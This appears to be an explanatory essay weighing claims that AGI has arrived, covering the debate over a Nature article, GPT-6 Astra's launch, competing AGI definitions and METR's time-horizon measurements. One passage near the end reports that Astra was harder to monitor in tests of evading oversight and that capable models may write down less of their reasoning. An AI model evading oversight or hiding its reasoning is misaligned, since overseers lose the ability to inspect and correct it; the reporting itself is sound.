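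No machine could pass this test, because its mechanism produces everything it does. Vannacci says AGI is possible in principle, but his criterion seems to exclude it. Saying that a model predicts tokens also describes only what developers trained it to do, and leaves open what it learned in order to do it. Leon Bergen, the linguist among the four, says of these systems that "we do not understand why we were successful".

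The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, denies that this is a question of best explanations. He argues that however convincing a stage magician is, we know the magic is simulated because we know what kind of methods magicians use. Similarly, he says, computers manipulate symbols without regard to their meaning, so better results only make for a better simulation. He also compares the definition in *Nature* to defining gold as a yellow metal, which would also include pyrite.

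The comparison with gold is partly fair, because a definition based on tasks cannot distinguish real intelligence from a perfect imitation. But chemists have an agreed test for telling gold from pyrite, and there is no agreed test for whether something grasps a meaning. Feser relies on an account of how minds work that his opponents reject. A reader of his blog asked which specific behaviour computers will never produce if he is right. If there is none, his argument could be correct and still have no bearing on what AI systems will do.

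Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, makes the more practical objection that engineers design language models to produce the outward signs of thought, so using those signs as proof of thought is circular. This is a serious problem when the evidence is a five-minute chat, but a much smaller one when it is a mathematical proof, which is valid or invalid regardless of how the model that wrote it was designed. Salvaggio accepts something similar for computer code, which either runs or doesn't.

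### Facts and words

*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the article, describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of abilities, so the answer to the question in the article's title may be yes in one sense and no in another. It also notes that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people use for superintelligence, so some readers probably rejected a bigger claim than the article makes.

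Much of the dispute would survive complete agreement about the test results. Marcus and his co-authors cite *A Definition of AGI* as evidence that the original standard is still out of reach. Chen and colleagues could accept that paper's 57% for GPT-5 and reply that individual people have gaps too. Other parts of the dispute are open to evidence:

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help to settle it |
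|---|---|---|
| Can models solve problems unlike those in their training? | fact | new tests that developers could not prepare for |
| Do they keep track of how a situation would change? | fact | altered cases, and studies of what happens inside the model |
| Do they signal when they are likely to be wrong? | fact | comparing their stated confidence with their errors |
| Must intelligence include a body, self-chosen goals or fast learning? | words | agreement on a definition |
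| How many gaps can a "general" system have? | words | agreement on a threshold |
| Could a system pass every test and understand nothing? | philosophy of mind | no test of behaviour |

The evidence on the first question has changed most since February. Marcus and his co-authors wrote that the mathematical results of the time mainly recombined known techniques on fairly obscure problems. That was reasonable then, but it is harder to defend after the results on the Riemann Hypothesis and ARC-AGI-3's private games.

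People also often put this question badly by asking whether models only "interpolate" between examples they have seen. If a new text has a 90% chance of falling within the range of the training data on each of 100 independent features, its chance of falling within the range on all of them is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. As a contributor to Leiter Reports explains, nearly everything a model does is extrapolation by that measure, so the distinction is of little use.

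### What a supervisor needs to know

The legal philosopher Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, says that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes decide partly for political or practical reasons that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model can't learn those reasons from the opinions it is trained on. A reader replied that this shows that models lack knowledge, not intelligence. Whichever is right, a court considering using a model to draft its rulings needs to know that the drafts will differ from what its judges would have written, in which kinds of cases they will differ, and whether a judge reading a draft could tell.

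The court also has to decide whether the system may issue rulings or only suggest them. A mediocre system that issues rulings by itself could easily do more harm than a brilliant one whose drafts a judge rewrites. Chen and colleagues largely agree with their critics about autonomy. They hold that it doesn't make a system more intelligent but does make its design and governance more urgent. David Danks, one of the two philosophers, told Johnson that he is concerned about systems that affect the world without a person in between.

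The word still affects how people behave. Marcus and his co-authors fear that officials who believe a system is generally intelligent will give it trust and authority it has not earned. Someone convinced that language models merely mimic thought may make the opposite mistake, assuming that they can't do much damage and leaving them with access they should not have. Salvaggio observes that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. The same applies to breaking into a hospital's computers.

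## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

Seven months after the article in *Nature*, two company leaders made a similar claim about one product. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after its largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that Astra might turn out to mark the arrival of AGI, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). A few days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, went further and said that AGI had arrived (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026).

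Brockman's claim was vaguer than the headlines. He said "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). But he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). In his reply to Huang, reproduced in ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026), he allowed that the new era might have begun with Astra, the model before it or the one to come. This makes his claim hard to test on any one model. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim AGI.

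Huang had already said that AGI was here earlier in the year, on Lex Fridman's podcast. According to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. He may have had a more demanding standard in mind by September, but he did not state one. Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and his post mentioned 400,000 more that would soon be running. He could still be right, but Nvidia's commercial interest is a reason to want other evidence.

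The AGI Society, which represents researchers who have worked on general AI since before the term was popular, examined both claims a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition, test or threshold. The claims can still be assessed against definitions that other people have published.

### OpenAI's definition: most economically valuable work

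OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To qualify, a system must be good at many kinds of work and able to do that work without someone directing each step.

Astra is more autonomous than OpenAI's earlier models. Business Standard reports that it completed 72.6% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had completed 65.7%, taking about 75 minutes per task. Astra also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whole workflows. But these figures alone do not show whether a trained office worker would have done better.

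OpenAI built GDPval in 2025 to make that comparison. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, in 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. A task might call for a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Another professional in the same occupation compares the model's work with a person's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of its comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

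The 83% figure includes ties, so it does not show that the model outperforms professionals most of the time. A model that won 45% of comparisons, tied 38% and lost 17% would score 83% while outperforming the professional less than half the time. GDPval also supplies clear instructions and the necessary files, whereas much of a professional's job is finding out what a client wants. It covers only work that people do on a computer, so it does not measure the ability to build houses or care for patients at the bedside.

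A popular variant of GDPval is no help here because it compares models with one another. An AI judge picks the better of two models' responses, and the results produce an Elo rating, as in chess. If one model's rating is *d* points above another's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A model with a 200-point lead therefore wins about 76% of the time. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the variant, ranked GPT-5.5 first in April, with a rating of 1785. Even a very high rating of this kind can't show that the leading model does better work than a person.

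AI systems did much worse on the Remote Labor Index, a harder test published in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI. It consists of 240 complete projects that freelancers had already sold to clients, such as product animations, architectural designs and small games. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best AI agent at launch met that standard on 2.5% of the projects, weeks after the GDPval result of nearly one half.

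The two results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a project has ten parts, and an agent gets each part right 70% of the time. If the parts are independent, it gets the whole project right about 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Real projects are messier, and many on the index need video or three-dimensional models, which agents handled badly. But a client who pays for a finished project cares about the whole, and that seems the right standard for "highly autonomous" systems. The 2.5% result is weak evidence about Astra, since models improved a great deal in the eleven months between them.

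TechRepublic found no GDPval score in Astra's launch materials and thought this odd for a supposed AGI. *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, an article in the Swiss newspaper Blick, found some further indications of performance in those materials, but no single figure that would settle whether Astra is AGI. It also reports Brockman's practical argument that one system now solves hard scientific problems and does ordinary office work through the same programs people use. This is good evidence of breadth, but it falls well short of showing that Astra outperforms people at *most* valuable work, so OpenAI has not shown that Astra meets the company's own definition of AGI.

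### Ten cognitive abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and more than 30 other researchers, defines AGI as an AI that can match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", with no economic criterion. It scores AI systems on ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human test results and which underlies most modern IQ tests. Each ability is worth 10 percentage points, and AGI means a score of 100%.

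| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability's score is the sum of scores for narrower skills. For example, GPT-5's score of 7 for on-the-spot reasoning comes from 2 out of 2 for deduction, 2 out of 4 for induction, 2 out of 2 for working out what other people know, 1 out of 1 for planning and 0 out of 1 for adapting to feedback.

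Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The test measures, for example, whether a model can recall a film it watched with the user last weekend or apply a format the user explained earlier in the week. Developers compensate by putting long records into the prompt, which *A Definition of AGI* calls a "capability contortion". Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a similar setup, which preserves the model's reasoning during a game. That score is no evidence that the model would remember the game a week later.

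Hendrycks and his colleagues did not rate Astra, which came out eleven months later, but its most famous results would add little under their scheme. They place ARC puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 was only 3 points short of full marks. Astra also scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, but this would add nothing because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. Perfect results on both kinds of test would raise GPT-5's 57% to 60% at most. The other 40 points depend mainly on memory, perception and speed. Astra may well have improved on those too, but someone would have to test it to find out.

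Adding up the scores allows strengths to make up for weaknesses. A system with no long-term storage could still reach 90%, as *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to solve this by replacing the ordinary average with a family of averages. For *n* abilities with scores *s*,

average = ((1/*n*) × Σ *s*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give low scores more influence. As *p* approaches 0 the formula gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean. A system with scores of 90 and 10 on two abilities would get 50, 30 and 18 respectively. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

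The idea is sensible, but the numbers depend on an arbitrary choice. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing the zero with 1%, a difference hardly anyone would notice in practice, would have given about 39%. He also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5 Pro's 18% on ARC-AGI-2, but two percentages on unrelated scales can easily agree by chance. The original table of ten scores is more informative than either total.

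### A formula for universal intelligence

Both of these definitions use people as the standard. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed one in 2007 that does not. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The symbol π stands for the agent, which can be a person or a program. Each μ is an environment, a set of rules that take the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that could run it. The sum Σ covers every environment a computer could run, and the result, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

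The term 2^(−*K*(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Suppose only three environments existed, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. An agent that earned 0.9, 0.5 and 0 in them would score 0.9/4 + 0.5/8 + 0/32, or about 0.29. A specialist that earned 0 in the two simpler environments and 1 in the most complex would score 1/32, or about 0.03. AlphaFold would also do badly on this measure, because it can do nothing in nearly every environment.

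Nobody can calculate Υ, because no general method can calculate *K*. To be sure of finding the shortest program for an environment, someone would have to run every shorter program to see what it does. Some of them never finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which. Υ also depends on the programming language. If switching languages makes one environment's program 20 bits longer, that environment's weight falls by a factor of about a million.

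Researchers have designed tests that approximate the idea. AGI Society mentions one by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, which generates interactive environments automatically and suits agents of very different speeds and abilities. ARC-AGI-3 is similar in spirit, but its designers chose games that people can solve, whereas the formula gives no extra weight to such tasks. Legg and Hutter also set no score at which AGI begins. Their formula helps define precisely what "general" might mean, but it cannot confirm or refute anything Brockman or Huang said.

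### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who also co-wrote a reply to the *Nature* article, pointed to a concrete list when he responded to Huang. He and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, had drawn it up in late 2024 for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. The ten tasks are:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists, and know when to laugh
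- read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check
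- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, also with little or no help
- make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, again with little or no help

Success at eight of them would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, on the account in AGI Society.

There is good evidence that Astra can do perhaps two of these tasks. One is learning new games, which ARC-AGI-3 tested, though its games are much smaller than commercial ones. The other is translating proofs into a form that can be checked. Days after the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra translated it. AGI Society rightly warns against crediting Astra with the discovery, because one system may not be able to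 do alone what several can do together. It added that the proof still needed independent scrutiny.

The list is concrete, but it includes standards that hardly anyone could meet, such as those for winning a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. Only two failures are allowed, so a system that failed at both books and screenplays would have to make a Nobel-level discovery to pass. A system could therefore do everything a well-educated adult can do and still fail. Astra has not shown that it passes, but failing would be poor evidence that a system lacked human-level generality.

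### The full human range

Demis Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with every cognitive ability that people have. He includes original discovery and continual learning, which is the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. He has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. This would be a good test if anyone could run it properly, but relatively little text survives from before 1911, and a model might fail just because it had too little training data.

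AGI has not arrived by this definition, and Hassabis did not claim in October 2026 that it had. He forecast that it would take two to three years. Earlier in the year, according to Mint, his forecast had been three to five, so the midpoint fell by a year and a half in well under a year.

Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who first promoted the term AGI, has a similar reservation about originality. He told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. This is one expert's impression, and speed is very useful, but doing familiar work faster is much closer to OpenAI's economic definition of AGI than to Hassabis's idea of it.

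The full range also includes much that nobody had tested on Astra when the claims were made. AGI Society compared the model's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, and found that Astra had not been directly evaluated on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's conversation test and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. The older proposals also include the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and the Employment Test, in which a machine has to do the jobs people do for a living. The missing results don't show that Astra would fail, and it might do very well on some of these tests.

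### The argument that language models are the wrong path

Some researchers think the whole approach will fall short, however good the next score is. Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do badly on material unlike what they have learned from. He thinks the mind has different parts that work in different ways, and that predicting sequences is only one of the things it does, so he favours systems that combine several methods. He says "Maybe we don't need AGI right now," and R&D World reports that his favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which does only one job but does it superbly.

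He also argues that more training will not make language models reliable. A model may make things up or harm people even when its developer has told it not to. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, he says such models are useful mainly because they let society think about what real AGI would be like. He responds to the idea that larger models will solve the reliability problem by pointing out that the steady gains from scale are an observed trend, like Moore's law for computer chips, and that such trends can end.

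Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and long led AI research at Meta, argues that text contains too little information for a system to learn how the physical world works. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. By that estimate, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, roughly as much as all the text used to train a very large language model. He proposes instead a "world model", a network that learns from video and other sensory data to predict in outline what will happen next, ignoring unpredictable details, and uses those predictions to plan.

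LeCun also argues that if a model has a small chance *e* of going wrong at each token and can never recover, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 0.1% and 5,000 tokens, this is less than 1%. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that a model can never recover is doubtful. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back, and an agent that writes code can run it and fix what fails. The argument from vision has a weak point too, since people who are blind from birth receive no visual data and still reason well.

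The ARC-AGI-3 games and the recent mathematical proofs count against Marcus's broader prediction. But games and mathematics are both closed worlds with clear rules, so these results don't refute LeCun's point about the physical world. Marcus could also reply that current systems are no longer pure language models. They use calculators, search engines and programs that check proofs, and he has recommended combining methods all along.

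Supporters of language models describe the same tools differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who co-wrote the Noema essay, told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, so a system that masters it gains access to a much wider range of abilities, including other programs that make up for its weaknesses. People who lose language through brain damage, by contrast, may still do mathematics and play chess. Brockman claims that the debate about how far text models can go is over, and that they will reach AGI (Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). OpenAI had just abandoned video generation to concentrate on text models, which is consistent with his belief.

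More success by the combined systems will not settle the dispute as long as both sides can claim it as evidence. It would help to know which results disappear when the tools are removed, and whether a model can keep learning after release without a harness that stores its notes. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, says in Musser that a truly intelligent system should also be more compact than a human brain and learn better from far less reading. No current language model comes close to meeting this condition.

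### Is "AGI" an empty term?

Other critics think the question of arrival is not worth answering. Siegler calls AGI a marketing term, and the history of its use partly supports him. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was "not a super useful term". Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* collects similar remarks from others, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has "always disliked" the term, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce, who called it marketing "hypnosis". Gizmodo suspected that companies were dropping a promise they could not keep, but within the year OpenAI's president was welcoming reporters to the AGI era.

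The mockery rests on a more serious argument, that a scientific term should let people predict something they could not predict without it. Once someone knows Astra's results on each test, calling it "AGI" does not help them predict how it will do on the next one. People who agree about every result can still disagree about the label, as they did over the *Nature* article. Blick adds that as long as AGI is a feeling, nobody can refute it.

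The term may also do harm. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that it creates an illusion of consensus, because people use the same term for different goals. The term also lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for and how to tell whether it works. Krakauer is struck by how little the AI debate has drawn on psychologists' work on general intelligence, which at least has an agreed statistical definition.

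Defenders of the term "AGI" usually point out that many useful words are vague. Biologists, for example, find "species" useful without having a single definition of it. Treating generality as a matter of degree also helps with prediction, as Zhu's comparison of benchmark scores showed. This is a reason to measure how general a system is, but the critics seem to be right that it is no reason to look for the day on which AGI arrived. Calling Astra "today's most general model" is more informative than calling it "AGI", which mostly shows which definition the speaker prefers.

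### What depends on the label

Until recently, a great deal of money depended on how AGI was defined. Under OpenAI's early agreements with Microsoft, its largest backer, OpenAI's board could decide that the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft would then have no rights to the technology that followed. Leaked documents reportedly defined AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* objects that a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions. The profit-based definition may have made sense for dividing profits, but it measured sales as much as intelligence.

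The companies have since removed most of the clause's force. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they agreed to fix OpenAI's payments to Microsoft through 2030, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, and Microsoft's licence through 2032. According to the account Siegler quotes, when a reporter at the Astra briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. So he could say "we're there" without starting a legal dispute, though a year earlier the same words might have cost one of the companies billions of dollars.

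One of OpenAI's commitments still depends on what counts as AGI. In its Charter, the company promises to stop competing with and start helping any project that shares its values and takes safety seriously, if that project comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which is close to Hassabis's forecast. But the Charter does not specify who would judge the odds, and OpenAI has a strong incentive to choose a demanding definition of AGI because it would be the one that had to stop competing.

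Rules about named capabilities are easier to apply than rules about AGI. OpenAI had decided in advance that a "critical" cybersecurity capability meant, roughly, finding and exploiting unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. When it concluded that Astra could reach this threshold, it delayed the release for more safety testing and later restricted the most powerful features to a small group of trusted testers. It did not have to decide whether Astra was AGI to do this. *A Definition of AGI* similarly separates AGI from AI that can design pandemic pathogens, attack critical infrastructure or do AI research without people, and notes that such systems could arrive before or after AGI. But a list of named dangers covers only those that someone thought of, and a general system's breadth makes it more likely that the list misses something.

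Public warnings are harder to make precise. If executives announce AGI and daily life doesn't change, people may pay less attention to the next warning, even if it concerns something specific and urgent. An official who waits for experts to agree that AGI has arrived may still be waiting long after a dangerous system is in use. The September announcement led to no new checks. The American review of Astra that Brockman cited was voluntary, and Europe had no check before release, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

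OpenAI admitted at the same launch that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight. This admission received less attention than the claim of an AGI era, but it is far more useful to supervisors. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said that more capable models can solve hard problems while writing down less of their reasoning, or sometimes none. He told reporters that OpenAI would "withhold scaling" if its ability to monitor its models fell below a certain level. TechRepublic, which quotes him, gives no figure for that level, and outsiders would need one to know whether the company had kept its promise.

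## METR's time horizons: how fast the length of completed tasks is growing

Neither Brockman nor Huang said what would count as AGI. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, measures something more definite: the length of the tasks an AI system can finish on its own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the "50% time horizon", which is the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Because the horizon is based on how long people take, a model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

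### From human times to a curve

METR's test suite for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, nearly all related to software. The examples in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) range from looking up a fact to training a classifier, and the longest tasks take people about 30 hours. Software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task in total. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR finds these engineers mainly through its staff's professional networks, and they have about five years of relevant experience on average.

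METR takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so one very slow person has less influence than in an ordinary average. If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, and the ordinary average is 5. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate.

Each model then attempts the same tasks, usually several times, and a program marks the results. Models generally succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits an S-shaped "logistic" curve to each model's record:

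ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *t* is the time a task takes people, *p* is the model's chance of completing it, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the slope, which determines how much the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%.

For example, a model might have a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. A 1-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the right-hand side is 1.2 and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−1.2)), or about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, which gives 23%. For an 80% chance, the left-hand side must be ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings below 4 hours, so the model's horizon falls from 4 hours at a 50% success rate to about 48 minutes at 80%.

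In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that unreliability is the main problem with these systems. The example supports him, since that model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about a minute. The method is also least reliable at high success rates. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) explains that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. As a result, a model that improves on hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

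When a model has a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length, there are apparently some it can do and others it cannot, rather than an even chance of success on each attempt. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. They would expect about 60% if the attempts were independent. This consistency helps users who can learn which tasks the model can do, but the time horizon does not identify those tasks.

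### From minutes to a working week

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
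| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | – |

The first five rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The figure for Astra is third-hand, from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites the technology news site The Information. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that a curve-fitting mistake had inflated recent models' horizons. Correcting it lowered them by up to 20%, so the January figures for the newest models are probably a little high.

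If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew nearly 700-fold between GPT-4 and Astra. That is about nine and a half doublings in three and a half years, or one every four and a half months. In January METR gave three doubling times for different periods:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| since 2023 | 130.8 days | 7 times |
| since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times |

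Growth seems to have sped up, but some of the apparent speed-up comes from METR's choice of tasks. On its earlier suite of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. After METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, it was 89 days. The changes lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

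The shape of the trend is also uncertain. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable statistical models to the January data. All four fit that data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next major revision on 20 November. The revision added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. According to Faisal, the length of task that leading models can complete is still doubling, about every 3.6 months.

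A doubling every 3.6 months means horizons grow tenfold in a year. This rate is slower than January's figure for the period since 2024, which works out at 2.9 months, and faster than the 4.3 months for the period since 2023. The task suites differ, so neither comparison shows much. The update is good evidence that exponential growth continued on longer tasks, but not that it accelerated again.

METR also gave models work that calls for judgment. It chose tasks relevant to automating AI research, which it had just investigated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the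 designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models have improved at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, though a design can presumably meet a minimum standard and still be one that no researcher would use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

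The usual explanation for the gap is that reinforcement learning needs a reliable check, and a new research direction may take years to prove good or bad. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to check. METR's results on judgment tasks are consistent with that warning, although two tasks are a small sample. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who was about to join the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and said much more work was needed.

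### Is a longer task a harder one?

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI based on which systems completed it, and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time.

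They found that the difficulty of tasks for an AI rises fairly steadily with the time a person needs to do them, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. An AI whose horizon rose from 4 minutes to 15 may therefore have barely improved. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is also much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

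To check their version, Nguyen and Fithian held back groups of tasks and predicted how the systems would do on them. Their predictions were better than those from METR's kind of curve on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. The two approaches nearly agree for the strongest systems, so the criticism makes little difference to recent horizons.

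Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to minutes, and the rescaled estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly. So the order and spacing of systems on METR's chart seem sound, even where the conversion to minutes is doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty may again level off or rise steeply as tasks get longer. If it levelled off between, say, 40 and 400 hours, models could cross that range quickly without becoming much more capable.

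Outside software, the time a task takes people may be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian point out that when METR tried its method on video-understanding tasks, human time and AI success were only weakly related. A separate study of a broad range of paid work also found that human time predicted AI success poorly. A statement that an AI "can do a week of human work" is safe only for the kind of work in METR's suite.

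### How much depends on the human times?

The human times may also be inaccurate because of who set them. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls these people an extremely small and biased sample of METR's peers, and thinks the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

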